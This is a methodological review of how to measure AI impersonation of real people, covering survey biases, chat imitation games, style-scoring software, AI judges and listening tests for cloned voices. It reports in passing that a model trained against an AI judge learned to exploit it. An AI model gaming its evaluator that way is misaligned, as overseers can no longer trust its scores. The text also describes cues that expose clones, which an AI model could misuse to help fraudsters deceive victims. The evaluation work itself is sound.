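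Diamond and colleagues suggest including nonexistent products in the screening questions and excluding people who claim to have bought them. Similarly, the evaluator of Helen's voicemail could include an invented colleague in the earlier survey about who knows whom. Asking people to type a word they hear, as the draft questionnaire does, shows that their sound works but not that they listened to the voicemail, so it would help to ask at the end what the caller wanted. The evaluator should set the exclusion rules in advance and apply them equally to every group. An answer such as "a robot" could be an accurate description of a bad clone, even if it looks careless.

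Respondents who know that the survey is about AI may also listen for flaws they would never notice at work, and fewer of them will accept the clone. Suspicion affects how people judge genuine recordings too. In an experiment by Lavan and colleagues, good clones made listeners doubt real voices, but all the listeners knew that some voices were artificial, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a warning.

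Respondents may learn by accident that AI could be involved, from the study's title, the name of an AI laboratory on the consent form or an answer option that mentions AI. Diamond and colleagues advise hiding both the sponsor and the purpose from respondents and interviewers, which prevents most of these accidental warnings. To measure the effect of a warning, the evaluator can warn a random half of each group. Whether the warned or unwarned half is more realistic depends on how suspicious people are of an ordinary voicemail. It also helps to ask everyone at the end whether they suspected AI, and when.

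### The dispute over asking why

The original Eveready and Squirt surveys asked people to explain their answers, and most confusion surveys still do. In the same issue of The Trademark Reporter as Swann's history, the trademark lawyer Charles Henn argues that these explanations can't show what caused the confusion. Henn relies mainly on a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In their experiments, people often couldn't say what had influenced them. Their explanations resembled the predictions of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation, which suggests that both groups were inferring a plausible cause.

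Henn suspects that surveyors first asked people why they gave their answers because, without control groups, they needed other evidence that similar names had caused the confusion. Now that control groups provide better evidence, the reasons people give can do harm. In one packaging case, the judge discarded most of the respondents whom the survey had counted as confused because their reasons mentioned features that the plaintiff had not complained about. In another case, however, a court largely disregarded both sides' surveys because neither had asked why.

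Some experts defend the question as a way to catch careless respondents. Henn would not object if they used it only to remove people who type "asdfgh", but he thinks other checks do this better. Other experts use the reasons to confirm that the survey worked, for example by showing that people noticed the similar names. Henn replies that this assumes the reasons are accurate, which is what is in doubt. He accepts the more limited use in the FACEMAIL survey, where people mentioned the similarity to Facebook's name. Their answers showed that they remembered Facebook and had made the comparison, but not how much confusion the similarity had caused.

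Henn's case against counting reasons is convincing, but it doesn't require evaluators to drop the question. Swann also thinks the question is no longer necessary, but still includes it because courts look for the answers. In the draft survey about Helen, the answer "she says so at the start" is useful because it alerts the evaluator to a possible problem with the script. But if 60% of people mention the voice and 20% mention the invoice, the evaluator can't conclude that the voice fooled three times as many people as the invoice did.

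### What a control group cancels

A control group works best against a bias that adds the same number of answers to both groups. The table shows how other biases differ.

| Bias | Usual effect on the share naming the target | After subtracting the control group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading wording | Too high | Mostly gone, if it affects both groups equally |
| Yes-saying | Too high | Gone, but net confusion is slightly too low |
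| Guessing a famous person | Too high for a famous target | Gone, if the control suggests the same person |
| Guessing from a faint resemblance | Too high | Still there |
| Demand effects and poor line-ups | Too high | Still there if the clone is the obvious match |
| Order effects | Either | Still there if the order favours the clone |
| Inattention | Either | Net confusion is too low |
| Warnings about AI | Too low | Net confusion is usually too low |
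| Unfamiliar target | Too low | Net confusion is too low |
| Treating reasons as causes | Either | Still there if coders use them to change answers |

Some guesses remain in a survey's results even with a control group. For the wine name WINEBUD, a control group would remove the people who guess Budweiser for any drink, but not those who guess it because they see the letters "bud", since a good control name wouldn't contain those letters. Only a question about confidence can separate these guessers from people who firmly believe that Budweiser's brewer makes the wine.

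Yes-saying can raise the share naming the target while lowering net confusion. In the earlier example, 46% of the test group and 14% of the control group believed that Helen was speaking, a difference of 32 points. Suppose a random 10% of people in each group say yes to everything. The figures rise to about 51% and 23%, but the difference shrinks to 29 points, because some of the yes-sayers would have accepted the clone anyway. Inattentive people who give the same answer whatever they hear have a similar effect. A developer that wants its system to look harmless therefore has little incentive to remove either kind of respondent.

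A warning about AI can distort the results more. If it halves the share of each group that believes Helen is speaking, the figures fall to 23% and 7%, and net confusion drops from 32 points to 16. Comparing the clone with the real Helen corrects for this, because belief in the real Helen would also halve, from 82% to 41%. The clone would still have 47% of the effect of her real voice (16 ÷ 34), the same as without the warning. But if the warning makes people listen for the flaws of synthetic speech, it will reduce belief in the clone more than belief in the real Helen, and this percentage will fall too.

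## Testing imitation in written conversation

People who hear Helen's voicemail in a survey can't reply to it, but if Tom gets the same request as a text message, he can ask which supplier she means and use the answer to judge whether the sender is really Helen. An imitation that is convincing for one message may not stay convincing over ten, so a survey about a single item can't show how well an AI system imitates someone in a chat. To test this, researchers have had people chat with imitations of somebody they know.

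### One partner at a time

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, recruited 114 acquaintance judges for 12 targets. Each chat followed the same steps:

1. The judge saw a topic and started a text chat with a partner, who was either the target or an AI system imitating the target.
2. The two took turns for three minutes, and each could send several messages in one turn.
3. The judge decided whether the partner was the person they knew or an AI, rated the partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human") and gave a reason.
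4. The researchers told the judge who the partner had been.
5. The judge went on to a new partner and a new topic.

Some topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, required a system only to match the target's style. Others, such as a favourite holiday, also required knowledge of the target's life. The two kinds overlapped, because a judge could bring up a shared memory while discussing pizza. The researchers also varied the order of the systems and made each one type at its target's speed, with random pauses, so that timing wouldn't give it away.

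The prompted models in the table received a sample of the target's chats and information about the target's life. The fine-tuned model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trained further on the target's own messages.

| Partner | Chats | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted | 90 | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 93 | 42.1% |
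| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with information about the target's life | 108 | 44.4% |
| The real target | 285 | 70.5% |

The real targets passed in 70.5% of chats. In the other 84 of 285, judges mistook someone they knew for an AI. A perfect imitation, typing exactly what the target would have typed, would be mistaken for an AI just as often, so 70.5% is the ceiling for this test. We should therefore compare the best system's 44.4% with 70.5%, not 100%. It passed about 63% as often as the real people did.

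Shi and colleagues did not include a model that knew nothing about the target as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 44.4% depended on resemblance to that person. Judges had to choose between the person they knew and an AI, with no option for "some other human", so a system that wrote like an ordinary student might have passed because it didn't seem like a machine. A human impersonator in some of the chats would have shown how often judges accept the wrong person.

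Telling judges the correct answer after every chat could also have affected the results. It gave them practice at spotting imitations, which Tom would never get. It may also have taught them that most of their partners were AI systems, which took part in about 72% of the chats. Judges who noticed this would have had good reason to answer "AI" more often, lowering the pass rates of both the imitations and the real people. Shi and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy or ratings from one round to the next, so the effect was probably small. Still, an evaluator loses nothing by withholding the answers until the last chat.

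How often judges texted with the target and how much experience they had with AI both predicted how well they did. Closeness was not a significant predictor, and even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted with the target. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chat would fool Helen's colleagues should ask how often they message her, as well as how well they know her. Most of the judges were technically skilled students in their early twenties. Shi and colleagues suspect that other people would be easier to fool, but they didn't test this.

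The most reliable way to catch an imitation was to ask about something current or local, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or the partner's current location. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work because the systems stayed in character. Questions about current events are probably less useful now, since a system that can search the web could describe the halftime show. It would still have trouble with "What's that noise outside your office?" if Tom were sitting in the same building.

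The systems also failed in different ways. The prompted models were too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned models sounded more like the target but sometimes changed the subject or their opinion for no reason. Models with information about the target's life sometimes forced it into conversations where it didn't belong. Judges have little time to notice such lapses in a three-minute chat, so the pass rates might be lower over an afternoon of messages.

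### Two players at once

In the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues put the judge in a chat room with two players, called X and Y, who both claim to be the same friend. They discuss a set problem for up to ten minutes, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The judge then says which player is the real friend and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.

Players can be disqualified for asking personal questions unrelated to the topic. Without this rule, a judge could end the game by asking "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" But Tom would be wise to ask Helen that kind of question, so the game mainly tests manner and is weaker evidence of whether an impersonator would pass a determined check.

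Impersonators won 13 of the 30 all-human rounds. In those 30 rounds, judges who chose wrongly were 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who chose correctly. The group of three whose members were closest to one another got every round wrong, while the next two closest groups got every round right. Close friends may be better judges, but they are also better mimics. With only ten groups, the pattern could be due to chance.

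In the AI version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated the target, one of the researchers, using his old messages and descriptions of himself. Twenty of his friends took part in pairs, believing that all the players were human. In the first round, one friend judged while the other competed with the AI to imitate the target. The second round had only human players, which maintained the deception. In the third round, each friend separately had to choose between the AI and the real target.

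| Judge's choice | Rounds in which the judge chose the AI | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI or a friend imitating the target | 7 of 10 (70%) | 40% to 89% |
| The AI or the real target | 7 of 20 (35%) | 18% to 57% |

Neither result is distinguishable from chance. If the judges had guessed at random, results at least this far from an even split would have occurred 34% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second.

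Wellyanto and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a system beats a friend of the target, that it beats the target, and that it is indistinguishable from the target. If a system imitating Helen wins 90 of 100 rounds against her colleague Priya but only 10 of 100 against Helen herself, it has beaten a friend of the target, perhaps because Priya is a poor mimic, but almost nobody would confuse it with Helen. A system that wins 80 of 100 rounds against Helen has beaten the target, but it isn't indistinguishable from her. Judges who choose the same player so consistently must be noticing a difference, even though they usually mistake the system for Helen. A system that judges can't distinguish from Helen would win about half its rounds against her.

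A win rate near 50% over a few rounds doesn't prove that judges can't tell the AI from the target. If the AI wins 7 of 20 rounds, its true win rate could be 50%, which would mean the judges couldn't tell the two apart, or 20%, which would mean they usually could. Showing that two players are indistinguishable takes far more rounds than showing that one is clearly better.

The drop from 70% to 35% is hard to interpret for other reasons. The judges had already read the AI's messages before they met the real target, and half of them had spent a round imitating him. The target had to type in two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself. He also built the system, designed the test and chose the judges from his friends. A stronger study would recruit several targets who had no part in the research and vary the order of the rounds.

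### What gave the AI away

Interviews after the all-human games revealed twelve kinds of cue, covering writing style, personality and facts about the person's life. Most groups relied on only four: word choice, small habits such as typos and emojis, how conscientious the player seemed, and how outgoing they seemed.

The AI picked up the target's style but overdid it. Judges complained about too many emojis and about the greeting "Yo bruh", which appeared three times in the same format. One noticed that the AI used "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation, but the target usually used it at the end. An evaluator can check for both problems without judges by comparing how often and where in a conversation a phrase appears in the imitation and in the target's real messages.

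The AI was also too agreeable. When one judge called the players incompetent, it didn't object, though the judge thought the real target would have. The AI repeated itself, replied to several people's points in one tidy paragraph and ignored a mention of New Orleans, where the target had travelled with the judge. It had been instructed to stay on topic, which may explain some of this behaviour.

When asked at the end, only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI, and none of the six mentioned its response time, which was close to that of a typical human player. The question may have given some people the idea. The judges' explanations are no better evidence of causes than the reasons people give in surveys. To find out whether emojis gave the AI away, an evaluator would have to run some rounds with fewer emojis.

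### Comparing the two designs

The best system passed in 44% of chats in the *IMPersona* experiment, while the AI won 35% of its rounds against the real target in the Personal Imitation Game. These figures are closer than they look. We can estimate how the best system would have done in *IMPersona* if the judges had chatted with it and the real person together.

The calculation uses d-prime, the gap between the two pass rates after each is converted into a position on the normal curve. 70.5% corresponds to 0.54 and 44.4% to −0.14, so d-prime is 0.68. When a judge chooses between two players, the expected rate of correct answers is the share of the normal curve below d-prime ÷ √2. That value is 0.48, which gives 68% correct, so the judges would have chosen the AI in the other 32% of rounds. This assumes that their impressions of the real people and of the AI varied by the same amount. The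 close match may also be luck, because the other experiment had only 20 rounds.

A forced choice has the advantage that a generally suspicious judge can't reject both players, but it is less realistic, since Tom normally hears from one Helen at a time and can decide that something is wrong. A judge who finds both players unconvincing still has to name one of them, so the AI may get a win it wouldn't have earned alone. Testing one partner at a time is better for estimating how many people a fraudster would fool, while a forced choice is better for comparing two systems.

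Every model in these two experiments dates from 2024, as does the one that acquaintances judged in the Individual Turing Test. No study seems to have tested a 2026 model with acquaintances as judges, so there is no good estimate of how often current systems would pass. They are far more capable in general but may not be better at imitating private individuals. Gupta and Ishihara used software to score six models available in January 2026, and five almost never matched their targets' style.

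### Counting shared words

Acquaintances are scarce, and each can judge only the few targets they know, so developers often use automated scores. The simplest scores measure how many words an imitation shares with the target's real reply to the same message.

Suppose Tom asks whether to pay the new supplier, and Helen's real reply is "fine, pay them today". One system writes "yep go ahead". Another writes "That sounds fine. Please go ahead and pay them today." The first imitation shares no words with Helen's reply, so it scores zero on word overlap, although she might have typed exactly that on another day. The second contains all four of her words, so it has perfect recall, the share of the real reply's words that appear in the imitation. Its precision, the share of the imitation's words that appear in the real reply, is only 40%, because four of its ten words are hers.

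The choice between recall and precision can reverse which of two methods scores higher. Guo and colleagues calculated both scores for the five methods in the Individual Turing Test. The method that the volunteer's acquaintances found most convincing had the lowest recall, 0.16. The method with the highest recall, 0.36, was one that acquaintances ranked among the worst, though strangers had preferred it to the real person. The acquaintances' favourite had the higher precision of the two, at 0.16 compared with 0.11.

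*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a paper about copyright, cites earlier work showing that such scores agree poorly with human judgments of creative writing or subtle differences in style. The scores are useful for checking whether a system has the facts right or has copied whole sentences, but they can't show whether it sounds like Helen, because she could have said many different things.

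### Measuring style with software

A style embedding is a list of numbers that represents how a text is written. Texts by the same person should have similar embeddings even if the topics differ. Gupta and Ishihara used style embeddings to score their imitations of Amazon reviewers. The average distances between embeddings are more informative than the success rates alone.

| Texts compared | Average distance |
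|---|---|
| Two reviews by the same person | 0.20 |
| A Gemini 3 Pro imitation and the target's reviews | 0.30 |
| Two reviews by different people | 0.37 |
| A Claude Opus 4.5 imitation and the target's reviews | 0.38 |
| A GPT 5.2 imitation and the target's reviews | 0.45 |
| A Grok 4.1 Fast imitation and the target's reviews | 0.49 |

GPT 5.2's imitations were further from their targets than one person's reviews typically are from a stranger's. If the software measured only whose style a text resembled, a failed imitation should score about as badly as a stranger's review. The worse score suggests that the software was also measuring something the model's texts had in common. Gupta and Ishihara found that each model did have a recognisable style. Other software was about 87% accurate at identifying which of the six models had written a review, or whether a human had.

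Forensic linguists use authorship verification software to decide whether a particular person wrote a disputed text. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite texts in the style of people whose emails, text messages or tweets they had collected, then ran six verification methods on the results. The methods rejected most of the imitations, and giving GPT-4o more elaborate instructions did not consistently help its imitations pass.

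However, some of the methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by the wrong person. One method rejected imitated emails at a rate 69% higher than its usual rate for emails. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the targets, who tended to repeat their favourite words and phrases. They suggest that some methods may therefore have been inadvertently detecting AI text. A friend reading three messages on a phone might not notice the difference in vocabulary, so a rejection by the software doesn't show that the imitation would fail to fool people.

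The texts were also rather artificial. For the text messages and tweets, GPT-4o had to rewrite a string of unrelated messages by somebody else, which is not how a fraudster would use it. And verification software is vulnerable to attacks designed to mislead it. Gupta and Ishihara cite an experiment in which such attacks made verification systems accept an impersonation up to 78% of the time.

Evaluators can partly tell whether an imitation sounds like a machine or like the wrong person by comparing imitations with one another. Suppose a system imitates Helen and nine of her colleagues. For each imitation, the evaluator ranks the ten people by how close their real messages are to it. If the system has learned nothing about individual styles, the right person will come first about one time in ten. If the right person comes first seven times in ten, the system has captured some of what distinguishes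 these people's writing, even if the software can tell that a machine wrote all ten texts. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which tested how well models imitate ordinary writers' styles, took another useful precaution by running an AI-text detector alongside authorship verification.

### Using an AI as the judge

A language model can also do the judge's task. It can read hundreds of chats, which would tire a human judge, and it can explain its answers, but its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text.

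Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave GPT-4o the beginning of a text and two continuations, one by the original author and one by a machine, and had it pick the author's. When GPT-4o had also written the machine's version, it picked correctly for 96% of the fiction but only 33% of the podcast transcripts, where guessing would have scored 50%. A style embedding was right for 70% of the fiction and all of the transcripts. Text messages are more like speech than like a novel, so an AI judge that does well on prose may be unreliable on chats. The task was also to tell human text from machine text, which doesn't require recognising a particular person.

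An AI judge needs samples of a person's writing to recognise them, and the choice of samples can distort the score. *SeenRef* (2026) reports a test with models adapted to imitate individual online commenters. Three Claude models acted as judges and saw three real comments by the person before choosing between two candidates. The table shows how their answers changed when the imitating model had learned from those same comments.

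| Choice | Judges saw new comments | Judges saw the training comments |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the imitation of this author over an imitation of another author | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Picked the imitation over the author's real comment | 10.9% | 21.3% |

Judges chose the imitation over the real author almost twice as often when they saw the training comments. The imitation's output hadn't changed, but it probably echoed those particular comments in addition to the author's general style. The evaluator should therefore divide Helen's messages into two sets before the test, one for the imitating system and one for the judges. *SeenRef* has no results from human judges, but the same precaution makes sense for people who don't know Helen, since they also need samples to compare.

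### When developers train on the test

Developers can also use an AI judge to train the imitation. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model when an AI judge picked its reply over the real person's as the genuine one. The targets were people who had chatted with AI assistants or commented on Reddit. The researchers then showed 360 people who didn't know the targets samples of each target's writing and two replies, and asked which reply was real.

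Strangers picked the trained model's reply over the person's real one 57% of the time for the chats and 50% for Reddit, with a margin of about 5 points each way. A version trained to match the content of the real reply scored 50% on the chats and 52% on Reddit. The new method therefore had a clear advantage only in the chats. As in the Individual Turing Test, strangers probably chose the imitation more often there because it fitted their idea of the person better than the real reply did.

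Matching what a person says and matching how they write turned out to be separate abilities. GPT-5's Reddit comments covered much of what the real users had said, partly because the comments were so long, but an AI judge didn't find them much like the users' own writing.

Wang and colleagues also compared AI and human judges. In most conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as accurately as the majority vote of about six strangers. This supports using the model in place of strangers, but not in place of Helen's friends, who may judge differently.

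A system trained in this way may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that their model produced replies that the AI judge rated as more human than the real ones. They limited the reward for such replies and used a different AI judge for the final evaluation. Anyone testing a commercial system should ask whether the developer trained it against an AI judge and, if so, which one. A high score from that same judge would be poor evidence, so the evaluator would need human judges, or at least an unrelated model.

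### Agreeing with the target's answers

Researchers usually test a digital twin with a questionnaire, asking the person and the twin the same new questions and comparing their answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies of this kind with 164 outcomes, such as how likely somebody was to share a news article.

They measured accuracy as 1 − (average difference between the person's answer and the twin's ÷ range of the scale). If Helen answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too.

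| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model given the person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random numbers. Giving the twins all of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, and by almost nothing over one given details like age, education and religion. The gain in correlation was larger. Suppose that two people of similar background answer 2 and 4. A model that relies on demographics may predict 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order, which raises the correlation.

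Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the results overall. The twins varied less than real people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which suggests that their answers all shifted towards the model's own typical answer. They also tended to get every factual question right, although the people they represented did not.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a digital twin's accuracy should be judged against how consistently people repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier set of twins with an average accuracy of 0.72, which was 88% of the accuracy that people achieved when they answered the same questions again. But the earlier study didn't compare its twins with a model given only demographic facts, so the 88% doesn't show how much the twins had learned about each individual.

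Even a perfect questionnaire score would not cover how Helen writes, which is most of what Tom has to go on.

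## Listening tests for cloned voices

The clone in Helen's voicemail has to sound like Helen and like a human being, but it doesn't have to hold a conversation. Researchers test whether a clone sounds like its target with an identity task, in which listeners judge whether two recordings come from the same person. They test whether it sounds human with a real-or-AI task, in which listeners judge whether a machine made a single recording. Reports often merge the two results.

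### Same speaker or different speakers

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people who had recorded themselves reading sentences and answering open questions. They made each clone with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, from the person's first two recordings. They then used the clone to generate speech with the same words as that person's other recordings, so every real clip had an artificial counterpart. The clips lasted 5.4 seconds on average and ranged from under a second to 53 seconds.

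In the identity task, each listener judged 40 pairs of clips, 30 of scripted sentences and 10 of unscripted answers. The clips in a pair always contained different words. When both clips were real recordings but of different people, the researchers had used software to find a second speaker who sounded like the first.

| Pair | "Same person" answers (median listener) |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
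| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Two clones of one person | 100% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11% |
| A real recording of one person and a clone of another | 4% |
| Clones of two people | 0% |

The paper's abstract rounds the 83% to "approximately 80%", the figure most often repeated. That figure should be reported with the figures for real pairs, because listeners who say "same" to almost everything would also accept 80% of the clones.

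Listeners also varied a good deal, which the medians don't show. While 59% of them accepted every genuine pair they heard, only 27% accepted every pair with a clone, and a quarter accepted no more than 69% of the clones.

Listeners rarely mistook clones of different people for the same person, so the software did not make everybody sound alike. But when two clips were of the same person, listeners were more likely to accept the match if both were clones than if one was a real recording. Some of those who rejected a clone may therefore have noticed a change in sound quality rather than a different voice.

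The instructions may have made the clones more convincing. Listeners did not know that any of the voices were artificial, and Barrington and colleagues asked them to "focus only on the identity of the person talking" and not on how the person was talking. Listeners who noticed an odd rhythm therefore had a reason to ignore it that Tom would not have.

An average across many speakers can't show whom a system imitates well, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular person is at risk needs results for that person's clone. Tang and Groh had about ten listeners judge each of 400 clones of public figures. Most listeners accepted the clone as the real speaker in 58% of cases and rejected it in 26%, and listeners split evenly on the rest. With so few judgments per clone, some of this spread is chance.

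Tang and Groh also blended each target's clone with the clone of another speaker. Listeners answered "same" for 24% of the blends with at most a tenth of the target's voice, 37% of the roughly even blends, and 50% of those with more than nine-tenths. A rise like this is a useful check on an identity test because it shows that listeners' answers depend on the voice.

### Real or AI-made

For the real-or-AI task, Barrington and colleagues played single clips, half of them real and half cloned, to 300 other listeners, who did not know the proportion. The listeners recognised 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real clips as real. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) says they were correct "about 60% of the time", which applies the rate for clones to all clips. The overall rate was about 64%, so the error is small here, but it would be large if listeners strongly favoured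 one answer.

The results of the two tasks don't show that most clones both sound like the target and pass as human. Suppose that one group had judged the same clones both ways, accepting 83% as the right person and 39% as real. The share passing both tests could be anywhere from 22%, if the failures overlapped as little as possible (100 − 17 − 61), to 39%, if every clone that sounded real also sounded like its target. To find out where in this range a system falls, an evaluator would have to ask the same listeners both questions about each clip, with the identity question first so that the mention of AI doesn't influence their answer.

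Barrington and colleagues also found that listeners judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones, and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. Unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the two effects. They suggest that people who suspect a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the conversation going. A test that uses short, scripted clips may therefore overstate how well a clone would fool someone on a long call.

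Many listeners mentioned background noise when asked how they had decided. Six of the real clips convinced every listener who heard them (about 30 per clip), and these contained noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um". But across the whole set, background noise had no significant effect on accuracy. It would be a poor guide on the phone, where real calls are noisy and a fraudster can add noise to a clone.

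### Separating skill from suspicion

"Listeners detected 60% of the fakes" can describe people with some skill or people with none. The answer depends on how often they also call real clips AI, which is the false alarm in this task. As in the chat experiments, d-prime combines the two rates:

d-prime = z(share of AI clips called AI) − z(share of real clips called AI)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, z(60%) is 0.253 because 60% of the area under the curve lies below that point. If listeners label 60% of AI clips and 30% of real clips as AI, d-prime is 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78. If they label 60% of both kinds as AI, d-prime is 0.253 − 0.253, or zero. They still detect 60% of the fakes, but someone who answered "AI" at random 60% of the time would, on average, detect the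 same share.

The formula assumes that each clip sounds artificial to the listener to some degree, and that the listener answers "AI" when that degree exceeds a personal threshold. AI clips sound more artificial on average, and d-prime is the distance between the averages for AI and real clips, measured in standard deviations. A more suspicious listener has a lower threshold, which increases the share of both AI and real clips they call AI but leaves d-prime unchanged. With a d-prime of 0.78, a trusting listener who calls only 10% of real clips AI will correctly identify 31% of the AI clips, while a suspicious one who calls half of the real clips AI will identify 78%.

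The largest recent listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game with clips from 138 speech systems. It compared the results with those from a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 players and 13 systems. The share of fakes that players caught barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but the share of real clips they accepted fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more distrustful of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

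Players had become both more suspicious and less able to tell real clips from fakes, with d-prime falling from 1.21 to 0.92. If they had only grown more suspicious, enough to call 36% of real clips fake, they should have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. Some of the change may be due to the clips, since the 2026 game used newer collections of real recordings as well as newer fakes.

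The average over 138 systems also includes many that a fraudster would have no reason to choose. Players caught 77% of the fakes from one family of models but only 61% of those from commercial services. The players were volunteers who learned the correct answer after every round, and their accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen.

### Clones compared with generic AI voices

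Lavan and colleagues tested whether AI voices produce hyperrealism, an effect found in experiments with faces, where people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real ones. They used ElevenLabs to make 40 clones, each from about four minutes of speech, and 40 generic voices that didn't copy a specific person. Listeners heard one sentence in each voice, and neither type produced the effect.

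The clones came very close to the real voices. In the experiment that mixed clones with real recordings, listeners' average d-prime was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance, compared with 1.30 for generic voices. A second experiment that included all three kinds of voice gave 0.13 for clones, which was distinguishable from zero but still tiny.

The university's headline for the study, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is roughly true of the clones but false of the generic voices. Listeners judged the generic voices to be human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the real voices they heard alongside them. The same generalisation appears in the paper's summary for the public.

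The experiment shows that people can't reliably pick out a good clone of a stranger from a single tidy sentence, but it doesn't show that Helen's colleagues would mistake her clone for her. The listeners did not know the speakers, and nobody asked them whether a clone sounded like the person it copied. Lavan and colleagues also chose recordings without obvious reading mistakes, and removed breaths, background noise and other flaws from both the real and the artificial ones. This was a fair way to compare "ideal" versions of each, but it took away some of the things that make a real voicemail sound real.

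The table puts the real-or-AI results on one scale. The d-primes come from each group's average rates, so they can differ slightly from averages of individual listeners' scores, such as the 1.30 above.

| Test | AI clips called AI | Real clips called AI | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Müller and Choong, 138 systems | 71% | 36% | 0.92 |
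| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 59% | 19% | 1.11 |

The studies used different speakers, clips and instructions, so the rows are not a ranking of cloning systems. For example, both sets of clones came from ElevenLabs, but Barrington and colleagues left the speakers' hesitations in.

Readers can use the same calculation to check published figures. For generic voices in their second experiment, Lavan and colleagues report a d-prime of 2.93, but the d-prime calculated from their percentages is about 0.86. *Can You Tell It's AI?* reports 37.5% accuracy and a d-prime near zero for its 22 listeners. With equal numbers of real and AI clips, accuracy that low would mean a d-prime of about −0.64 or lower, so at least one figure must be wrong.

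### Familiar voices, video and phone calls

Most people in these experiments judged strangers' voices, whereas many real impersonations copy somebody the victim knows. Listeners may not recognize even celebrity voices. Tang and Groh asked listeners to pick the first speaker's name from four options or say they didn't know, and in 78% of judgments listeners did not pick the right name.

Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, tested clones of four American and British newsreaders, made with the open-source system TorToise from at least an hour of each newsreader's broadcasts. Thirty listeners in Germany first heard about 15 seconds of each real voice, then judged whether clips of 11 to 15 seconds were real or cloned. They correctly identified 63% of the clones and 70% of the real clips, which gives a d-prime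 of 0.86. This resembles the results for strangers, but these listeners had heard far less of each voice than someone who had worked with the speaker for years.

Gohsen and colleagues review an experiment in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a professor whom the participants knew. Participants recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time. Gohsen and colleagues don't report how often participants called the professor's real voice fake, so we can't calculate d-prime to determine whether they were bad at telling the voices apart or just reluctant to call their professor a fake.

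Other evidence suggests that familiarity with a speaker helps listeners detect a clone. When Kuch and colleagues invited comments from followers of two social media creators, many said they recognised the cloned voice, often adding that it differed from the original. But the researchers used an older open cloning system, attached the voice to a rather stiff animated character and did not ask followers whether the voice was real. Lavan and colleagues also expect a clone to be less convincing to people who know the speaker's voice well. No large study has tested this with a current system, so the effect of familiarity remains uncertain.

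Gohsen and colleagues also tested whether distraction makes listeners easier to fool. While listening, participants watched digits on a screen and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 66%, compared with 68% without the extra task, and the difference could easily be chance. Most participants found the double task no harder, so it may not have distracted them much, and the result may not apply to someone who listens to a voicemail while answering an email.

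The same 30 people then judged news clips with pictures, and accuracy rose to 75%. The pictures showed the events and never the newsreader, so this was not a test of video impersonation. The test also came last, after 48 rounds of practice. Some participants justified their answers by saying the news sounded implausible, although the real and cloned clips used the same words.

An experiment by Groh and colleagues with political speeches provides better evidence about video of known people. According to Barrington and colleagues, viewers distinguished real speeches from fabricated ones with at least 80% accuracy, and did worse with the sound alone. Politicians are unusual targets, however, because most viewers know how they talk and what they are likely to say. Few employees have watched Helen give many speeches.

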